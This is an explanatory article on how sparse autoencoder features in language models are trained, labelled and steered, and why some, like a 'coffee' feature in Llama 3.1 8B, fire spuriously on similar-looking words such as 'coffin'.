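# Spurious activation of sparse autoencoder features by similar-looking words

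## How sparse autoencoder features are computed, labelled and steered

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can describe. Each part is called a feature, and most features have a short label such as "references to coffee". Researchers use these labels to search for features, monitor them while the model runs, and choose which ones to turn up or down. But a feature sometimes fires on a word unrelated to its label. The title *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives an example. This error is called a spurious activation, or misfire, and it can arise at several points between the text and the label.

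### Tokens, the residual stream and unreadable neurons

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Common English words are often a single token, while rarer ones are split into fragments that they may share with unrelated words. Text in other scripts can be split into even smaller pieces. The tokeniser used in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) often splits a single Arabic letter into two tokens.

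At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in which this list has 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. By the middle of a model, the list at a token reflects both the token and the text before it.

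Most individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any extra ones must overlap a little with others. This works because only a few concepts are present at any token. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if many were present at once, interference between the overlapping directions would cancel the benefit. Some interference remains even with few concepts present, so when a token strongly expresses one concept, its activation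 will usually have a small component along the directions of several others.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes the residual stream vector **x** at one token and computes an activation for every feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is the feature's encoder direction. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, so it is large when **x** points the same way as **w**ᵢ. The bias *b*ᵢ is a fixed number that shifts the total up or down, and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. The feature fires on the token if the result is above zero.

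The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the features that fired. Each has a decoder direction **d**ᵢ, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the activations, plus a constant vector **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the directions and biases to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens (with every **d**ᵢ at length 1):

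$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The left-hand term measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the original activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, says this term prevents the encoder from learning a simple code that loses the original activation. The right-hand term is the L1 sparsity penalty. It increases with the total activation of the features, so training favours representing each token with few features. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

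In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

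The loss favours accurate reconstruction with few active features and has no term for meaning. If two things always occur together in the training data, no objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes.

Suppose a coffee feature has a bias of −1, and the vector at the token "espresso" has a dot product of 5.2 with the feature's encoder direction. The activation is 4.2, and the decoder adds 4.2 times the feature's decoder direction to the rebuilt vector. The vector at the token "tea" overlaps slightly with the encoder direction, giving a dot product of 1.3. Adding the bias leaves 0.3, which ReLU keeps because it is positive, so the coffee feature activates weakly on "tea".

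Training could silence the faint firing by lowering the bias to −1.5. But then "espresso" comes out at 3.7 instead of 4.2, and the rebuilt vector falls short. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe this trade-off and propose a way around it, the JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

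With the bias back at −1 and a threshold of 0.5, the feature's activation is zero on "tea" and keeps its full value of 4.2 on "espresso". Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replace the L1 penalty with a count of the features that fire (L0), because L1 shrinks correct activations along with incorrect ones. A drawback of the threshold is that it also sets the feature to zero on tokens where the concept is only faintly present.

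### Where labels come from

Training yields numbered features without names, and 34 million of them are too many to label by hand, so the standard procedure uses other language models. A program collects texts on which a feature fires, and a language model writes a label describing what they have in common. A model then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire in other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

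Cunningham and colleagues report results for the first five features of one SAE, with descriptions by GPT-4. The label "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, making it useless for predicting the feature's activation. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored higher, at 0.55, and correctly describes a feature that responds to spelling.

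A feature's label depends a good deal on which texts the labelling model sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature from 40 excerpts. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. Labels based only on the strongest firings were often concise and specific but didn't cover the rest of what the feature did. Sampling excerpts evenly from the whole range of strengths made some labels too broad to mean anything.

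Labels based on a feature's strongest activations are the most likely to hide a misfire. If a feature responds to a string of letters, and one common word supplies most occurrences of that string, forty excerpts may well include no other word that contains it. The labelling model will then give the word's meaning as the label, because the excerpts contain no evidence against it.

The usual labelling procedure is also based only on the texts that activate a feature, so it misses the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. They argue that the label for such a feature should describe its effect on the output.

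### What the labels are for

Some people use labelled features to interpret a model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that shows a classifier's mistakes alongside the features active on them. In one example, a feature correlates with a news classifier's mislabelling of science and technology articles as business. People can also monitor a model by watching for a particular feature to fire while it runs, which Bricken and colleagues list among the aims of the approach.

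Steering changes a feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers often use labels to choose which features to steer. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a project to make models less toxic, the researchers ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through SAEs and took the features that fired most strongly or on the most tokens. They then read the explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with machine-written labels, and discarded the features that looked irrelevant, which left three to eight per layer.

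### False positives, false negatives, precision and recall

A label divides all tokens into those to which the concept applies and those to which it does not. The feature divides them again, into tokens on which it fires and tokens on which it stays at zero. A spurious activation is a false positive, a token on which the feature fires although the labelled concept does not apply there. A false negative is the opposite error, where the concept applies and the feature stays at zero. Precision and recall measure how common the two errors are:

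$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all firings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all tokens to which the concept applies}}$$

Misfires lower precision and leave recall alone. (The SAE literature often writes "specificity" for precision and "sensitivity" for recall. Readers who know medical testing should take care, because there specificity means something else, namely the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

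Bricken and colleagues measured unusually cleanly how often a feature for Arabic script misfires, because a program can check whether a token belongs to Arabic script, which is not true of most concepts. Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so about one firing in five was a misfire. Even if the feature caught every Arabic-script token, it fired on only about 3 in 10,000 of the others. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, and for a rare concept even a tiny error rate produces a noticeable share of false alarms.

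Precision also depends on how strongly a feature fires. For the Arabic feature, it was 25% among the weakest firings and 98% among the strong ones. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand firings of each of four features on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. Strong firings nearly always matched the label, but weak ones matched it less well. For instance, a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

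Recall has had less attention. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them too. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges rated most of the texts that failed to activate the features as indistinguishable from the originals, so the failures seem to come from the features rather than the texts. A feature with a good label score can therefore still fail to fire on texts that contain its concept.

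Ronge and colleagues use "spurious activation" more narrowly, for features whose firing pattern clearly carries no semantic content. Some of these features fire on over 90% of all tokens, including one labelled as climate change that fires on 96.67%. Others fire very strongly on the special token that marks the start of a text. Researchers disagree about whether such features are defects. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that very frequent features often serve a function in the model, such as tracking position in the text. Even if such a feature is useful, a climate label on it is wrong nearly every time it fires.

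### Wrong label, string detector or leak

A misfire shows that a feature and its label don't match, but doesn't by itself show which is at fault. Ronge and colleagues note that in their own failed examples, the feature might mix several concepts, the machine-written description might be wrong, or the steering might have failed. For misfires on similar-looking words, it helps to distinguish three faults.

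When a label is wrong, the feature responds consistently to something a person could describe, but the label doesn't describe it accurately. This can be fixed without changing the SAE, by writing a new label from a wider sample of firings or from the feature's effect on the output. A more accurate label raises precision, because precision depends on both the feature and its label. This is also why Tian and colleagues kept labels out of their test. With labels, they could not have distinguished an inaccurate label from a feature that fails to fire.

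A string detector is a feature that fires on a token or sequence of letters regardless of its meaning in context. Such features can be useful to the model, like the one Cunningham and colleagues found for apostrophes, which the model uses to predict the "s" in words like "let's". But a string detector that is mistaken for a concept feature will fire on the string when the concept is absent and miss the concept when other words express it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. By its definition, a true reasoning feature must not fire on text that merely contains a word like "therefore" and must keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. An accurate label would stop people from misreading a string detector, but anyone who wanted to monitor or steer the concept would still need a different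 feature or an SAE trained differently. Raising the threshold does not help either, since the wrong word can activate the feature as strongly as the right one.

In a leak, the feature tracks the concept its label names, but it also fires weakly on inputs whose vectors partly overlap with the concept's, as with "tea" above. The natural remedy is a threshold. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding small activations down to zero can improve precision at the weak end without much damage to the reconstruction. Replacing the feature would discard a good detector, and broadening the label to cover every weak activation would describe the feature less accurately.

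Activation strength is the first thing to check, but it does not show on its own whether an activation is spurious. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for imprecise weak activations, including overlap between feature directions and slightly wrong labels. Strength might also reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how closely the input is related to it. In that case, some weak activations that look spurious carry information that a threshold would delete.

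## Documented cases of features firing on the wrong words

The coffee and coffin example comes from an attempt to repeat Anthropic's SAE results on a model that anyone can download. Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with one for the residual stream after each layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, or about a million in all. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia and were written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Below, 29/30028 means feature 30028 in layer 29.

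To examine a feature, they wrote a short passage and recorded which tokens the feature fired on. They also steered the model by adding the feature's direction, multiplied by a steering coefficient, while the model continued a prompt for 70 tokens. A positive coefficient should bring more of the labelled concept into the output, and a negative one should remove it.

### Features that respond to "coff" and "mor"

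Feature 29/30028 has the label "references to coffee". In a passage that mentions a coffeeshop and then coffins, it fired on both words, and Ronge and colleagues concluded that it responds to the token "coff". They then gave the model the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". The model continued with "coffin into the grave" without steering, and with "casket into the ground" when they steered the feature with a coefficient of −20. Steering replaced the word with a synonym, as one would expect if the feature responds to letters rather than meaning.

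It isn't entirely clear whether this feature fires on the word "coffee" itself. In the main text, they describe it as firing on "coffee" and related terms, and on "coff" more generally. In the appendix, they report that it did not fire on the coffee terms in a passage about a barista, and say that "coffee" is its own token. Both could be true if the tokeniser keeps "coffee" whole but splits the run-together "coffeeshop" so that it starts with "coff", as it seems to do with "coffin". They don't show how these words were split. If the appendix is right, the feature fires on "coffin" and misses most ordinary mentions of coffee, so its label fails on recall as well as precision.

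Firing on a fragment of a word does not by itself show that a feature's activation is spurious, because when the tokeniser splits a word, a feature can only fire on the pieces. All the coffee features that fire on "cappuccino" do so only on the piece "app", and nobody tested them on "apple" or "application". For feature 29/30028, firing on the same piece inside an unrelated word is evidence of spurious activation.

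Feature 18/6893, labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues steered it upward on two prompts. For "A country in North Africa is called", a coefficient of 10 changed the answer from Algeria to Morocco. For "My day starts", a coefficient of 15 produced a routine that used the word "morning" three times and did not mention Morocco. Steering the feature therefore promoted different "mor" words depending on which suited the prompt.

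### Features that respond to a word or phrase in any sense

In other cases, a feature fires on a different but related sense of the same word. Feature 18/14711 is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fires on exposure to noise and exposure to new ideas, which fit the label, but also on a photographer's exposure settings. When the feature was steered with a coefficient of −10, a sentence about the settings a photographer can adjust no longer ended in "exposure" and instead included the phrase "way a picture looks". A label such as "the word 'exposure'" would cover all of these firings.

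The word "exposure" might not explain everything the feature does. On a prompt about chemical experiments, the same steering replaced advice on protective glasses with advice on pouring and mixing chemicals. Neither version contains the word "exposure", so if the change is more than chance, the feature also represents something about hazards.

Feature 18/7546, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", depends on the preceding words. It fires on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", as in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", but stays at zero on "coffee" alone. When Ronge and colleagues steered it upward on the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about a glass of cold water at a coefficient of 5 and a glass of wine at 10, but did not mention coffee. Something like "whatever a person is drinking" would describe the feature better than its label.

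A feature can depend on context without misfiring. Feature 17/17320, whose label covers the origins and cultural significance of coffee, fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This doesn't seem to be a misfire, because the first phrase is about where coffee comes from, even though the token itself names a continent.

### The coffee feature that works also has a trace of "coffin"

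Ronge and colleagues use feature 18/9463, "mentions of coffee and related terms", as their example of a good feature. It fires on "coffee" and "espresso", and more weakly on words less related to coffee, but does not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It also fires on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model no longer mentioned coffee when completing a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product grown mainly in Brazil, and instead described something "100% natural".

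Their appendix includes "Coffin" in a list of test words for this feature. The colouring appears to mark "off" when the word stands alone, but nothing in the sentence "They lowered the coffin". It also appears to mark "efe" in "Covfefe" and "ffe" in a nonsense string containing "coffee". They give no activation values for these words and don't discuss the "Coffin" result.

This may be because a language model reads from left to right. If the tokeniser splits the lone word into "C", "off" and "in", nothing before "off" makes coffee unlikely, whereas "They lowered the" makes any drink unlikely. The tokeniser may also split a capitalised "Coffin" at the start of a text differently from "coffin" in the middle of a sentence. Either way, the feature seems to track coffee and sometimes fire on a similar spelling by mistake, since a feature that only matched letters would not fire on "espresso" or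 on Japanese text. Feature 29/30028 has nearly the same label and can also fire on "coffin", but only one of the two features tracks coffee.

### Five coffee features in one layer

Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for the café feature, and ran all five features on all fifty terms. They rescaled each feature's activations by its maximum, rescaled again within each set of terms, and added up the results. If the labels predicted which terms each feature fires on, the bold figure in each column would be the highest.

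| Feature and shortened label | Terms for 7546 | Terms for 9463 | Terms for 15276 | Terms for 17350 | Terms for 28590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7546: drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 9463: coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| 15276: coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 17350: cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
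| 28590: coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

It has the highest score in two of the five columns, and only narrowly in one of them. The wine and coffee feature scored 0.48 on its own set of terms, half of which were wines, while the feature for coffee-related experiences scored 3.38 on the same set. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels are no use for telling the features apart. That seems slightly too strong, because the café feature stands out on café terms.

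The test is also demanding because the terms are bare phrases, and feature 18/7546 needs words like "cup of" to fire. Some terms, such as "Refueling moment", would hardly suggest coffee to a human reader either.

Steering separates the five features better than the terms do. With the prompt "My favorite drink is", a coefficient of 2 was enough to produce coffee for three of them (9463, 15276 and 17350). The feature for coffee's cultural significance required a coefficient of 5. With that feature at 10, the model described a drink that began as a dark roast and turned into tea, and at 20 and 30 it wrote about tea estates and grades of leaf. The feature's label doesn't mention tea. The feature may concern how growers classify and sell such crops, but this is a guess based on a few broken sentences.

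The five features may be fragments of a broader coffee feature. Templeton and colleagues found that features tend to split when an SAE has more of them. The San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting would explain why the coffee features overlap, but it would not explain inaccurate labels.

The same problem occurs throughout the model. Ronge and colleagues found over 150 features with "coffee" in the label and ran them on a list of coffee terms. Every feature fired on at least one token, but "words related to coffee" (27/1729) fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica", and only five features fired on "macchiato". Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee", but steering with them had very different effects. At a coefficient of 5, the one in layer 6 made the model repeat the word "coffee",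 the one in layer 19 produced fluent text about coffee, and the one in layer 29 (29/30028) did not change the mention of a margarita.

Features that fire on over 90% of tokens, or mainly on the first token of a text, have a different fault that doesn't involve similarity between words. One feature labelled as the word "this" reaches an activation of 245 on the first token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) link such firings to unusually large values that Llama 3.1 8B produces on that token, and note that Llama Scope excludes it. Sun and colleagues removed the directions associated with very frequent features from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer such features. These features therefore seem to reflect the model itself rather than an accident of SAE training.

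### Chosen examples and Anthropic's specificity test

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and did not measure how often features fire on the wrong words. They say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, and argue that a few easily found failures are cause for concern if people want to use the method where safety depends on it. That argument is reasonable, but a dozen bad features out of a million could mean the fault is widespread or rare, and the study cannot show which. They also report features that behaved as labelled, including one for regret and mourning, one for "would have" and similar phrases, and one for lists (which also fires on dashes).

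Some of the odder steering results may be due to chance. Slightly raising a tennis feature changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a higher coefficient. Steering with a feature labelled for pigeons changed a hummingbird to an American robin. Each result is a single continuation, and a change of one word is weak evidence because the unsteered continuation of "My favorite drink is" differs between two of the paper's tables even though the random seed was fixed. The casket and mornings results are more convincing because they fit what the features fire on.

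The main evidence on the other side is the test in which Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the firings of four features. These were features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and the scale had four grades:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant throughout the context.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to the context but not near the marked text.
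- 2: it is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the context near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the marked text.

Only the weaker activations didn't match the features' labels. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They are related to the bridge in meaning, and none of the published examples is an unrelated word that merely looks similar. The feature was also the strongest on average for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian and Greek, so it can't be detecting only the English spelling.

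The test is good evidence that precise concept features exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because Templeton and colleagues picked the four features for their straightforward meanings and warn that they aren't representative. They also applied the same scale to randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons, but neurons aren't very specific themselves.

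Even if the features had been chosen at random, the measured precision would also depend on how often similar-looking words occur in ordinary training text, because the graded firings came from there. Suppose a coffee feature fires at full strength on both "coffee" and "coffin", and "coffee" accounts for 98 of every 100 firings in that text. A grader would find the feature 98% precise, but nearly all its firings on a funeral director's website would be wrong.

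Ronge and colleagues ran a small version of this test on feature 18/9463. They wrote four sentences for each grade and found that activations rose from grade 0 to grade 3. The grade 0 sentences were about quantum physics, Mesopotamian irrigation, polar ice and beetles. This test has the same gap, because none of those sentences contains a word that looks like "coffee", so they could not have revealed the misfire on "Coffin".

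### How a label hides misfires

Even a random sample of excerpts can easily miss a misfire. If 2% of a feature's firings are on the wrong word, forty random excerpts have a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of including none of them. A leak is much harder to find if the sample contains only the strongest firings. If "coffin" always activates the feature more weakly than "coffee" does, and the text mentions coffee often enough, the excerpts will never include "coffin", however often the feature fires on it. A string detector that fires equally strongly on both words is easier to discover, but only if the second word is common enough to appear in the sample.

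Scoring a feature's label afterwards does little to catch misfires. Suppose that, in a sample of a thousand tokens, a feature activates at 10 on fifty instances of "coffee", at 1 on five instances of "coffin", and at zero on the rest. A judge who predicts 10 on every "coffee" and zero elsewhere gets a correlation above 0.999 with the actual activations. If the feature also activates at 10 on "coffin", one in eleven of its firings is a misfire, but the correlation is still 0.95, which most people would accept as the score of an excellent label.

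Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled a hundred features per SAE, then judged from each label whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, which is a more general reason to distrust these scores.

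A model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still turns each token into the same starting vector every time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that token, and a label that names the token will score well. When Heap and colleagues instead fed a model fresh noise at every occurrence of a token, the scores fell to near chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Features of the random models tended to fire on one token or a few, while features of the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The label scores did not reflect this difference. Both a concept feature and a string detector whose label happens to name its most common word would be expected to score well.

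### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

Ronge and colleagues argue that features like 29/30028 undermine the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, because SAEs were meant to find human concepts, not sequences of characters. One could reply that the feature itself is fine, since it responds reliably to "coff", and that o4-mini labeled it badly.

The reply works fairly well for 29/30028. A label such as "words that start with the token 'coff'" would explain why the feature fires on "coffin" but not on the barista passage or "casket". Such a feature also has a plausible function, since it is near the end of the model, where the next token is determined. Sun and colleagues found features tied to particular letters at a similar point in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For one of these, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A rarer one acts mostly on tokens that begin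 with "br". The "coff" feature may do something similar, although nobody has checked.

The labelling procedure can also capture such a pattern when the excerpts show it. A feature in layer 1 (1/22048) has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". No human concept joins coffee and coffins, so the label is a fairly clear sign that the feature responds to spelling.

When Ronge and colleagues steered feature 29/30028 upward on "My favorite drink is", coefficients of 10, 20 and 30 all produced fluent text about coffee. The model probably wrote about coffee rather than coffins because the prompt was about drinks, so the feature could still be only about letters, even though the result seems to count against that. Steering the Morocco feature also produced different output on different prompts. Raising 29/30028 on the funeral prompt would settle the matter, but they only lowered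 it there.

This weakens a common argument for trusting labels, which is that steering a feature produces the labelled concept. Templeton and colleagues regard such results as compelling evidence for their labels. But testing feature 29/30028 with only the drink prompt would have seemed to confirm a wrong label. Steering can support a label only if the prompt also allows output that would fit the rival explanation.

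The reply works less well for feature 18/9463. It fires on "espresso" and on Japanese, so no description in terms of letters fits it, and adding "and sometimes coffins" to its label would only record the error. The label names the right concept, and the fault lies in the feature or in the model's representation of the fragment.

Ronge and colleagues use a two-part definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. On the appendix's account, feature 29/30028 fails the first condition for coffee, and a new label won't change that. Losing one of over 150 coffee features matters little, but the labels don't show which of the others have the same problem.

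The examples support one of the two conclusions, that nobody can tell from a label alone whether a feature will behave as described. They don't show the other, that SAEs fail to find concepts, because feature 18/9463 comes from the same collection of SAEs and responds to coffee in three languages.

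## Why features learn words instead of concepts

The loss of a sparse autoencoder has no term for meaning, so training can produce a feature for the letters "coff" as readily as one for the concept of coffee. Words have an advantage over concepts because every activation in the training data comes from a particular token's position.

### The current token and the next one

At each position, a language model's residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token. The word "coffee" has the same embedding in a recipe as in a report on commodity prices. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, then adds context from the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is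 the most likely to come next.

Activations in early layers mostly reflect the current token, and those in late layers increasingly reflect the model's prediction of the next token, so features for specific words are useful in both. Features that represent a concept regardless of wording are probably most likely to form in the middle layers. The coffee feature that worked best for Ronge and colleagues, 18/9463, comes from the middle of a 32-layer model, but a single feature is weak evidence for this pattern.

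Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the extreme case, a feature that fires on one vocabulary item and its variants. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models with up to 9 billion parameters. To count as a single-token feature, a feature had to pass three tests on its twenty strongest activations:

- The highest activation exceeds the second highest by at least 30% of its own value.
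- One word, in any capitalisation, fills at least 60% of the twenty places.
- The token is a complete word, which in practice means that it begins with a space.

One feature that passed, in GPT-2 Small, responds most strongly to "Parks". Its other top activations include "parks" and "Park", but also "parking" and "Recreation". "Recreation" is probably there because of the phrase "parks and recreation". A label such as "public parks" would describe this feature well on most texts, but not on texts about parking cars.

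In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features passed all three tests, or about 0.12%. The paper gives 1.48% because it divides the count for all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The count of 364 underestimates how many features respond to strings. Without the complete-word test, 4,227 features pass, nearly twelve times as many. The additional features respond to fragments and other tokens that don't begin with a space, and would include a feature for "coff" inside "coffin". Both counts exclude features that fire equally strongly on two different words, because these fail the first test.

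The Neuronpedia labels contained the top token for 64% of the single-token features and 8% of the others. Some labels in the remaining 36% may name the word in another form, such as "Egypt" for "Egyptian". Others may name the concept that the word usually stands for, which makes a string detector look like a concept feature.

Of the 364 features in GPT-2 Small, 331 were in layer 0, 17 in layer 1 and four in layer 2. Cho and colleagues infer that layer 0 encodes the token before attention has added much other information. Token identity is also available to an SAE even when the model has learned nothing, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs on random networks produce features for single tokens.

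Google's Gemma models appear to have single-token features spread over many layers, but Cho and colleagues counted them by a different method. They compared each feature's decoder direction with the embeddings of all tokens and selected features that matched one token far better than any other. This method can select at most 1% of the features in a layer. It selected between 0.5% and 0.96% in the first twelve layers of Gemma 2 2B, so the 1% limit may partly explain the even spread.

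### Does the model need its single-token features?

Cho and colleagues tested this by deleting such features one at a time. Wherever a feature fired, they subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own word. As a control, they deleted other features that fired about as strongly. They did this at every layer for seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs, 208 layers in all. In 178 of those layers, deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the controls did.

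Removing a direction that resembles a word's embedding should lower that word's logit, so this result might have been nearly guaranteed. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with control features that resembled an embedding just as closely. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

The effect is usually small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. For numbers it fell by 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The logits at the position of "coffee" are predictions for the token after "coffee", so the test measures how much a feature promotes another occurrence of its word. It gives less evidence about how the model understands the word it has just read.

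In Gemma 2 2B, with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, deleting a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early deletions had little effect on the output but disturbed the layers in between far more than late deletions did. This is what one would expect if early word features represent the input words and late ones help choose the output words. Feature 29/30028, the "coff" feature near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, fits this account of late features, since suppressing it changed "coffin" to "casket".

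The results also depended on the set of SAEs. After deleting each feature, Cho and colleagues checked how high the word ranked among the model's candidates at that layer. With Llama Scope, the collection that contains the "coff" feature, the word stayed within twice its earlier rank for 96–98% of the deleted features, which suggests that other features also represented the word. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, it did so for 62–71%.

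Cho and colleagues attribute this gap to how researchers trained the SAEs. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference might lie in the language models. Their results on Gemma 3 1B are better evidence for their explanation, because they tested two sets of SAEs on that model. The share was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with a set released by other researchers. The reason for this difference is still unclear. The activation function alone can't explain it, because the difference went the opposite way when they compared two activation functions with the model, layer and number of features held constant.

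If an SAE uses up features on the token's identity in this way, giving it that identity separately might improve it. A variant called the tokenized SAE is based on this idea.

### Why sparsity favours a recurring word

In the middle layers, activations contain both the word and much about its context. Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE may still keep the word and lose the context. They wrote about reasoning, where the cue word might be "wait" and the context is everything that differs between chains of reasoning. For coffee, the cue word would be "coffee" and the context would be whatever a text says about brewing, cafés, plantations or breakfast.

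Their model writes an activation as the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction **v**₁ is the cue, which is the same every time, and *a* is its strength. The varied part is a random vector **g**, with strength *b*. This vector spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, **v**₂ to **v**ₖ, which are at right angles to one another and to the cue, and its squared length is 1 on average.

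Ma and colleagues then suppose that the SAE has already learned exactly the right *k* directions. Without a sparsity penalty it could rebuild **h** perfectly, so any loss must come from the penalty. With the penalty, the best activations *z* are those that minimise

$$\Big\|\mathbf{h} - \sum_i z_i \mathbf{v}_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each activation can be worked out separately. If **h** has a component of size *c* along some direction, the best *z* for that direction minimises (*c* − *z*)² + λ|*z*|. When *c* lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, the best *z* is zero. Otherwise, setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty shrinks the component by λ/2, so a positive *c* gives *z* = *c* − λ/2.

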